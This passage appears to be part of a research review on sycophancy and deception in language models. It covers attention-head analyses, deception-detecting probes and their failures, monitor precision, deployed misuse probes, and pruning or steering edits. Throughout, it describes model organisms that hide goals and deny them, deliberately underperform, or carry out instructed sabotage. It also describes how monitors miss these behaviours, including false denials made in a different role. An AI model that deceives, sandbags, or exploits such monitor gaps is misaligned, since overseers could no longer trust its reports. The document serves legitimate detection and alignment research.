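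Pandey did not check whether removing the direction damages the model's handling of ordinary text. Someone with access to a model's weights could misuse these findings to make the model less truthful.

### Reading the same signal

To test how well the signal could be read, Pandey trained linear probes on 100 wrong and 100 correct user claims from the sycophancy task. Pandey then used them to separate 100 false statements from 100 true ones in the factual lying task, which covered different questions. Each probe read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, about 85% of the way through the layers. The AUROC was 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. All four fall short of the roughly 0.9 that Pandey considers necessary for deployment, so Pandey presents the signal as a diagnostic for alignment research rather than a deployable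 monitor.

These probes were trained to detect whether the user was wrong, and they run before the model has written any of its reply. Even a perfectly accurate probe would therefore flag every conversation with a mistaken user, including those in which the model corrects the mistake. A sycophancy monitor would also have to check whether the reply agrees with the user.

This may explain much of the disagreement with Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes did poorly on sycophancy. They labeled examples by the model's behavior, comparing replies that dropped its earlier answer with replies that kept it. Pandey instead suggests that probes trained on full activations pick up features specific to one task, while mean differences keep only the features shared across tasks. But Pandey's successful probes also used the full residual stream, so that explanation is incomplete.

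The probes probably wouldn't detect agreement on matters of opinion either. When Pandey gave models contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", several of the same heads again ranked near the top, but they wrote in a different direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between sycophancy and factual lying, the average cosine across the top heads ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model. Between the opinion direction and the factual one, it stayed within 0.14 of zero. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks changed agreement with opinions by at most 6.5 percentage points, up in some models and down in others. A monitor therefore has to measure the direction in which the heads write, because which heads are active isn't enough to identify the signal.

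### What further training leaves in place

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72. Removing the direction also had a larger effect in the newer model, so Pandey infers that Meta's update weakened the path to agreement but left the underlying signal in place. From Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, which is derived from it, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the head rankings barely changed (0.846 and 0.848).

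Company updates change many things at once, so Pandey also trained two models specifically to be less sycophantic, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two replies. In the 1,000 training pairs, the better reply corrected a mistaken user or agreed with a correct one. A control version used the same prompts but shuffled the preferences.

Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC for transfer from sycophancy to factual lying fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, both within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set beforehand. The Gemma result is weaker evidence of persistence, because Pandey used a middle layer where transfer was poor from the start. In both models, the training adjusted only small add-on matrices in the attention layers, which limited what it could change.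 It also targeted the behavior, so it doesn't test whether a reading would survive training directly on a probe's score.

Removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral left its separation of true and false statements intact before the training, but shrank that separation by 18% afterward.

The heads seem to exist before any post-training. In the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two lists already shared 7 of 15 heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option or an example with a wrong label. In three models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they produced without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting errors. Copying the untuned model's query and output weights for such heads into the assistant version barely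 changed how often the cues misled it.

Post-training thus seems to adjust when and how strongly a network uses these heads, but the effect depends on the training method. The final reinforcement learning stage made cues more effective in 12 of Gupta and colleagues' 13 comparisons, whereas Meta's update made Llama less sycophantic. Their circuit contributed only modestly to free-form answers.

Ying and colleagues found a larger change. Truth probes scored an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the untuned versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Timing may explain the conflict with Pandey, whose tests of probe transfer began with models that had already been through post-training. The separation that Ying and colleagues measured could already have happened by then.

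### Does a sycophantic model register the error?

A model "knows and agrees anyway" only if its activations distinguish false claims from true ones when it agrees with the false ones. Most of Pandey's measures average over all false claims, including those the model rejected. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of them, and those cases alone could produce a large average difference. Its factual accuracy was 69%, so some of its agreement may also reflect ignorance. When Pandey translated the shared direction into vocabulary, one end favored words like "none" and "neither" and the other favored "yup" and "agreed", so the direction may partly encode the reply the model is about to give.

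Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every false claim in the test set. Any difference in its activations between wrong and correct claims therefore occurred while it was agreeing. A probe trained on that difference reached 0.85 on plain true and false statements, which supports the view that the model's activations encoded the errors. But silencing the shared heads in this model reduced sycophancy, which doesn't fit the view that those heads suppress agreement.

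Pandey tested a stronger claim, that the network first reaches the right answer and then overrides it. The test used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into vocabulary scores as if that layer were the last. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies peaked before the final layer, at 127% and 89% above its final size, which Pandey interprets as a sign of late override. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such sign, since its gap was largest at the final layer.

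The peak doesn't prove that sycophantic replies began with the right answer, because a gap between two averages can grow when either one moves. When Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, the wrong answer appeared at the layer where the correct one normally does. The evidence for an error signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that a correct answer forms and is then suppressed.

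Behavioral tests have also examined whether models agree in order to please. If they do, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. All the models were told that only correctness counted. A user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This is evidence against the models seeking the user's approval, but a model could detect the error and still agree out of a habit that doesn't depend on the audience.

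Another possibility is that models treat the claim as evidence. In the same study, models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. But Wang and colleagues found that a user's stated expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, so models don't seem to weigh every sign of credibility.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) provides evidence for both sides in Qwen2.5-7B. When a user talked the model out of a correct answer, the probability it gave to its own answer being true fell by 0.85 on average, so the model seemed to doubt the answer it had just adopted. But Tran also trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, then applied the frozen probe later in the conversation. The probe's score rose when the model switched to a correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated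 a wrong one. The probe therefore tracked the answer the model stuck with rather than the truth. On new questions, this pattern held only in Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B. Still, it shows why a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may not measure what a model "knows".

Pandey is the sole author of a study with many experiments, and other groups' work tests only parts of it. Some of the twelve models are closely related, such as the three sizes of Gemma 2, so they are not twelve independent cases. All the prompts had a single user turn, so the study doesn't cover the common case where a user challenges an answer the model has already given. In that setting, Genadi and colleagues found heads that attend strongly to the user's words of doubt. Pandey's top heads in Gemma-2-2B attended to the same punctuation and template words whether the user was right or wrong, so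 the two studies may have found different mechanisms.

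## Detection studies: how well internal readings flag sycophancy and deception

Pandey trained probes to detect, before the model had written anything, that a user was wrong. Most researchers who build deception detectors instead label the model's own statements as honest or deceptive, and don't try to locate the attention heads that determined the answer. The best of these probes are now very accurate on some tests, but their accuracy varies greatly with the kind of dishonesty and how the researchers set the threshold.

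### How a deception probe is built

A widely used probing method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe each step in *Did you lie?* (2026).

The probe is a linear classifier trained to separate "honest" activations from "deceptive" ones. Its training examples are short statements of fact, each preceded by a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that tells the model to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut the last five words from each statement, presumably to keep the probe from learning how true and false sentences end, and then record the residual stream at one layer for the last five remaining tokens.

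Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by trying several. Ying and colleagues compared every fifth layer of Llama 3.3 70B and found that probes transferred best between kinds of truth at layer 33 of 80. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that small changes in layer produced large changes in recall.

A probe scores each token, so researchers also need a rule for combining the scores across a reply. The Apollo recipe averages them, leaving out the model's reasoning. Averaging works badly when only a few tokens reveal the behavior. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token reply score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.1. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that averaged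 within ten-token windows and kept the highest result missed 3%. Relying on the highest scores can cause false alarms, however, because a long text has more chances to produce a stray high score. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of these attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

Finally, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold by running the probe on Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and replies, and choosing the score that only 1% of the replies exceed. This step needs no examples of deception, but it assumes that honest replies in other settings will score about as low as the Alpaca replies.

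### Apollo's result and later tests of it

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model deceives: it conceals its insider trading, underperforms on purpose in a safety test, or plays a dishonest car salesman. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

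The researchers still did not consider this enough for a robust defense. They found that the probe sometimes reacts to deception as a topic, even when the model has no deceptive intent. The 1% figure may therefore be too optimistic for honest replies about fraud or insider trading, which are rare in everyday chat.

Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code set the threshold differently from the published method. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the chat replies and took the 99th percentile, while the published method first averages the token scores within each reply. With the corrected threshold, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, because the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks replies.

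They also tested the recipe on a harder kind of lie. On trivia questions where a system prompt led the model to lie, Apollo-style probes detected the lies reasonably well across 31 open-weight models, and better in more capable ones. The researchers then trained "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

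On these organisms, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, but the threshold from ordinary chat no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie in the last message?", had a somewhat better balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the organism's reasoning reached 0.82, although the lies were selected by their visible reasoning, which favored that method. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may help as one of several auditing tools.

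### Training on more kinds of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues attributed much of the earlier weakness to narrow training data and simple probes. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The falsehoods in it contradict something the transcript establishes, such as when an assistant reports that a test passed after its tool showed a failure. The labels don't depend on what a particular model believes, so the same data can train probes for many models.

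Most of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a one-word reply. In testing, the researchers often write the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. This cancels the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. They compare four kinds of probe, of which the simplest averages linear probes from several layers and the most elaborate, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that compares activations across both tokens and layers.

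The main tests involved AI agents working with software tools. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a harmful side task that the user hadn't requested, and the probe had to flag the steps that served it. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a similar test, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model. Simple linear probes were nearly as good as the others on most large models, but on Kimi K3's own activations they scored 0.89, while the two most elaborate designs scored 0.98. Performance was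 still improving at the largest amount of training data available.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors work a little. The agents committed sabotage because they were instructed to, and the researchers set each threshold using the honest steps in the test itself. On BashArena, they also had to ask the model specifically about "a hidden side task", because broader questions caused false alarms in long runs. An operator would not know in advance which question to ask.

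Another of their tests resembles a conflict between prompt and memory. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to another answer. With the reasoning removed, they used the axial probe to detect whether the model's final answer still matched its earlier one. In Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the probe was almost always right, but so was the simpler method of asking the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The probe had a clear advantage only in some of the smaller models.

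The probes also detected false answers about politically sensitive topics in models developed in China, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. Results on hidden goals were more mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. These figures are much better than Cooney and colleagues', but the new probes were fitted separately to each organism, and AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold set elsewhere would work. The model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" again did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the axial probe.

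### Transfer between kinds of dishonesty

A deployed detector will meet kinds of dishonesty that its designers did not foresee. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built the benchmark Liars' Bench in 2025 to test how detectors handle this, using lies that come from both prompts and training. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo-style probes and a second type of detector both scored close to guessing in many of its settings. The benchmark is now commonly used, and the research group EleutherAI describes a lie-detection contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams competed on a leaderboard inspired by it.

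Some of the detection failures may be due to incorrect labels. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model answers a question about hazardous science correctly in a neutral setting but incorrectly when the question suggests harmful intent. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check these examples, it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of those labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. A model trained for the benchmark to believe that its user is male acted on that belief in only 49% of new situations, so its denials of that belief may not always have been lies.

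*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when training language models to say whether they had lied, without using a separate probe. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on one form of sycophancy helped with other forms, but training on other lies barely helped to detect deliberate underperformance. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories did.

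Sycophancy was also the hardest category to label. Hopkins and colleagues first counted a reply as sycophantic if the model changed its answer to match the user's. Many of these changes turned out to be random variation, since adding an opinion sometimes also moved the answer away from the user's view. Such variation could inflate or blur the results of any study that relies on changed answers. Ying and colleagues also relied on changed answers, but they found the same pattern after keeping only cases where the model was confident or had first answered correctly.

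Their probes for factual truth barely detected sycophantic lies, and they offer a geometric explanation. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions counts every dimension equally, although activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

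The probes a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation, the probes' variance-weighted similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, so they would rank nearly all examples alike. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It can't predict performance on an unknown kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already fitted to that kind. The comparison is also a reason for caution about Pandey's finding that opinion and factual directions are nearly perpendicular, which used the ordinary cosine.

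Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested transfer between facts and opinions directly. In each conversation, the model first corrected a false claim or declined to endorse an opinion, and the user then pushed back. A probe read the end of the model's next reply to detect whether the model had given in. The table shows the AUROC.

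| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a single probe could detect sycophancy about both facts and opinions. In Llama, a probe trained on facts would miss much of the sycophancy about opinions, although one trained on a mixture scored 0.92 on each. Developers therefore have to test whether a probe transfers in each model. These probes had an easier task than a lie detector, because a reader could see from the conversation whether the assistant had backed down. A language model had labeled the replies from their text alone, so a probe would mainly avoid the need to run a second model.

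### What an alert is worth

False alarms outnumbered real cases in the earlier example, where 1 reply in 100 was a lie. Suppose instead that only 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a probe matches the lower end of Apollo's published range, with 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Among a million responses, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is

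950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%.

An operator would examine between 11 and 12 alerts for each real case. With the corrected recall of 73.2% from the role-playing test, precision would drop to 6.8%, or nearly 15 alerts per case. The probe would also miss 268 deceptive responses instead of 50. For half of all alerts to be correct at 95% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

An alert of this quality justifies a closer look at a reply, but not blocking it automatically or concluding that the model is deceptive. Only about 1% of the traffic would need that closer look. If a second check kept 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 90% of the false ones, precision would rise to 46%. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the probe's mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defenses for Anthropic's Claude models, offers some support for that assumption.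 It found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did.

False alarms are a worse problem with agents because a monitor may score every step. At a 1% false positive rate per step, an honest run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, but it would still be unwise for an operator to shut down an agent over a single flagged step.

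Sycophancy is a more favorable case because it is much more common. In Ying and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to match a user's on 8.5% of questions. At that rate, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be right in about 90% of its alerts, but sycophancy probes have not yet shown such low error rates in ordinary use. A system could also respond to alerts mildly, by rerunning the question without the user's opinion and comparing the answers, so a false alert would do little harm.

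### Probes in production

Google has given the most detailed account of probes in a commercial model. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. These probes target misuse, specifically requests for help with cyberattacks. In the study, the probes used activations from one middle layer, computed on the user's input and not on the model's reply.

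Because attacks are very rare, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of harmless coding prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised inside a story. They recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

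When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was also deploying probes on the model's internal activity to flag potential misuse in real time. Cyber Security News reported six new probes, all for cybersecurity, that measure activations while the model writes its response. In research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together.

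As described, these deployed probes are general activation probes that target cyberattacks and other misuse, not sycophancy or deception. None is known to read a located arbitration mechanism, such as the opinion heads or the heads that Pandey found. Even the deception probes in *Telling FIBS* read the residual stream at six layers spread through the network. Accurate detection hasn't required locating the mechanism, and the separate heads have so far been more useful for explaining sycophancy than for monitoring it.

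### What a monitor leaves undone

Hopkins and colleagues point out that a monitor doesn't change any answers by itself, so detection helps only if the operator can correct what it finds. They add that a lie detector scores assertions, so a model could hide a good deal by leaving things out.

A lie detector also misses falsehoods that the model represents as true, whether they came from training or from the user. Catching these requires checking the model's statements against an outside source, which a probe doesn't do.

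A model's beliefs may even depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one organism to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. It caught only 2% of the same denials when the prompt described the user as being on the free plan, where the organism had learned to behave normally. The researchers suggest that in this role the model "believes" it has no hidden goal. The mathematics organism may be similar, since its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of its deliberate underperformance. An auditor who questions a model in the wrong role could therefore receive a false denial that the probe does not flag.

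## Editing experiments: what else changes when sycophancy is reduced

An edit against sycophancy, unlike a monitor, acts on every conversation, including those in which the user is right or has pasted in a reliable source. An edit that makes a model harder to talk out of a correct answer may also make it harder to correct when it is wrong. A test that only counts how often the model gives in to mistaken users would miss this.

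### Choosing a thousand weights to remove

Shapira and colleagues tested for this loss in October 2026 by pruning two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model they collected 512 examples of sycophancy on multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly when nobody offered an opinion. The user endorsed a wrong option in half of the examples and only doubted the right one in the other half. Another 512 examples represented behavior worth keeping, half of them ordinary instructions and half factual questions without a user's opinion.

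They then gave every weight two scores. Let ℓ be the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a response. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If w = 0.02 and the rate is −5, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.1, which multiplies the probability of the response by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. The pruning score is the average of this quantity over the sycophantic examples. A high score marks a weight whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely.

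The preservation score is the average absolute value of the same quantity over the examples worth keeping. Without the absolute value, a weight that raises the loss by 0.1 on one good answer and lowers it by 0.1 on another would score zero, even though removing the weight would disturb both answers.

Shapira and colleagues first protected the 0.005% of weights in each weight matrix with the highest preservation scores. They ranked the remaining weights by pruning score, pooled the rankings from all matrices, and set the top 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible. Because each weight is scored separately, the scores can't predict the combined effect of removing 1,000 weights, so the evidence comes from the pruned model's behavior. As a control, they removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices.

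The first two columns of the table show how often Llama abandoned a correct answer on new questions. The last two show its accuracy on MMLU (exam questions across academic subjects) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

| Llama 3.1 8B | Gives in to a bare opinion or doubt | Gives in to an argument | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.4% | 89.7% | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| 1,000 chosen weights removed | 37.5% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 61.6% |
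| 1,000 random weights removed | 57.4% | 89.3% | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Mild system prompt | 21.8% | 79.2% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
| Steering | 55.0% | 85.3% | 45.0% | 21.6% |

In Qwen, pruning reduced the first figure from 51.3% to 29.4%. Pruning also worked against kinds of pressure that were not used to choose the weights. When the user named a wrong answer and kept insisting on it after the model had replied, the rate at which the model gave in fell from 84.7% to 48.6% in Llama and from 38.1% to 14.8% in Qwen. Across twelve general tests in each model, the largest drop in accuracy was 3.7 points, on a Python programming test in Qwen.

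Pruning was clearly better than the alternatives by the usual standard, which is to reduce sycophancy without lowering benchmark scores. The mild system prompt, which asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, reduced sycophancy in Llama more than pruning did, but it also cut Llama's accuracy by more than a third on both knowledge tests. The prompt had little effect on sycophancy in Qwen, and steering barely reduced it in either model.

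Pruning reduced factual sycophancy, but it did not consistently reduce inflated praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal views. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' evidence that different kinds of sycophancy have separate directions.

Pruning also carried over to new kinds of pressure better than a monitor did. The monitor, a linear probe that Shapira and colleagues trained on simple wrong suggestions, classified replies to reworded suggestions with at least 98% accuracy. When the user instead pushed back after an answer, accuracy at the same threshold fell to about 51%. The AUROC was around 0.8, so the probe could still rank these replies fairly well, but an operator would have needed a new threshold.

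### What the pruned models stopped accepting

The researchers then gave the pruned models claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools, and measured how much a claim changed the log-odds of the claimed answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Neither set of examples used to choose the weights contained such claims.

When Llama's first answer was wrong and a reliable source supplied the right one, the claim shifted the unedited model by 6.14 and the pruned model by 2.86. If the model initially gave the right answer a probability of 1%, the first shift would raise it to 82% and the second to only 15%. Pruning reduced the effect of a mistaken user less, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Llama, the edit therefore removed 53% of a useful response and only 35% of a harmful one. The result was better in Qwen, where the edit removed 25% of the useful response and 42%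 of the harmful one.

The pruned models could still learn from a prompt in other ways. In one test, arbitrary words such as "foo" stood for the categories of film reviews or news stories, and the model had to work out from examples what each word meant. Llama's accuracy changed by no more than two points, and Qwen's rose. Pruning seems to have specifically damaged the models' ability to revise an answer in response to a claim.

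Shapira and colleagues also repeated the weight selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. Of the weights chosen this way, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Rerunning the sycophancy selection on fresh examples reproduced 84.7% of the weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, while a selection based on plain factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy set by at most 1%.

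The overlap is partial but far too large to be an accident, and the use of factual questions alone doesn't explain it. If the agreement between reruns is the most one could expect, the overlap with updating from sources is a little under half of that. Some of the remaining weights may affect only sycophancy, and pruning just those would test whether an edit can reduce sycophancy without also changing how the model updates from sources.

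Another reason not to treat the trade-off as fixed is that Shapira and colleagues left corrections from reliable sources out of the examples of behavior to preserve. They wanted an unbiased test of how the edit would affect the model's response to such corrections. The experiment therefore shows the default result, and a developer who added these corrections to the preservation set might lose less. The researchers doubt that an edit will be enough, and expect that separating the two behaviors will take training that changes how the model represents them.

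### Less sycophantic models that also ignore good sources

The same pattern appears between unedited models. Shapira and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions where either the user or a credible source contradicted the model's first answer. Half of these contradictions were correct. Opus 5 appeared far less sycophantic, adopting the user's answer 21% of the time compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the credible source's answer far less often, 27% of the time compared with 98%.

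Opus may be more confident in its answers, which would make it harder to persuade, whoever is speaking. To rule out such differences between models, the researchers also compared each model with itself. They added system prompts that warned only about agreeing with the user, and steered the open-weight models. The more an intervention reduced deference to the user, the more it reduced acceptance of the source, with correlations of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

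A sycophancy score alone can't distinguish a model that rejects only unsupported opinions from one that also rejects good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that reducing sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update its answers. It pairs questions with short notes of concrete, sourced facts that support the correct answer, so that the model has evidence to respond to rather than a bare opinion.

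### Testing both sides of a topic

Steering can suppress a different kind of useful agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Matthew Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, one user thinks cats are better than dogs, and another thinks the opposite. Buchan prompted the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. A model that agrees with both users is deferring to them, but one that agrees with only one user may have a stable preference. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and usually rejected the reverse. A test that presented only the first view would have counted that agreement as sycophancy.

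Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. The steering vector was the mean difference between disagreement and agreement. Adding it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. It cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. The baselines were close, so they can't explain the difference between the two reductions.

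The direction thus lowers agreement in general, but it lowers agreement with true statements less. The size of this difference is uncertain. In another count from the same study, agreement with true statements fell by 20%, and in a separate series of runs at the same strength, it was only 72%.

The damage from steering also depended on the prompt. With a neutral prompt instead of the casual one, the unsteered model endorsed the sycophantic claims only 5% of the time. Yet steering did the most damage to true statements under neutral prompts, causing the 30-point loss described earlier. At the same strength, the loss under the casual prompt was only 3%. Leaving this edit on permanently would therefore do the most damage on neutral prompts, where the model showed little sycophancy to begin with.

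This happened even though the model represented the two kinds of agreement separately. Their activations varied along largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets of directions. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not "writable" by this method. The model's behavior predicted the edit's effect better than these measurements did. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the model's two agreement rates. The correlation between this number and the effect of steering was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones.

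The study covers one main model and 37 topics. An attempt to repeat it on Mistral 7B failed at the first step because steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to test what else changed. Six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste, and the model already rejected claims such as the Earth being flat. The 89% reduction therefore mostly measures deference about opinions and provides little evidence about whether steering would help a model defend a fact it knows.

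### Forecasting side effects

Shapira and colleagues and Buchan each looked for a side effect they had reason to expect, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for many at once. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviors, such as empathy, thoroughness and strictness in refusing requests, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed their target behavior. The researchers applied these at several strengths, and another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors. These include correcting misconceptions, resisting a false premise in a question and keeping to a supplied document, any of which an edit meant to reduce sycophancy might disturb.

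Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. On average, steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects come from what the vectors encode. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering made replies either more elaborate or terser.

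The cosine between two steering vectors poorly predicts how steering one behavior affects the other, explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that a cosine is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that allows for this. It needs a steering vector vᵢ for the behavior to change, a probe rⱼ for the behavior that might suffer, and a matrix W that estimates how activations change over the next few layers. They fit the probe and the matrix on ordinary text, without steering anything. The forecast effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

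(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

Steering behavior A can affect behavior B differently from how steering B affects A. For example, suppose W changes nothing, the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Steering A then raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine between the steering vectors is 0, which would suggest that the behaviors don't interact.

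For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting the size of effects. Knowing which behaviors are easily disturbed predicted the largest effects better, but that knowledge comes only from steering the model many times. The scores are open to question because one human rater agreed closely enough with the judging model on only four of fifteen behaviors. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still need to run the tests.

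Buchan suspects that the vector that suppresses agreement may partly activate the model's refusal mechanism, and cites earlier work in which overlap with a refusal direction predicted such effects. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that overlap and the measured change in refusals in any of their models, so a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction is weak evidence that a steering vector is safe.

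### Limiting the damage

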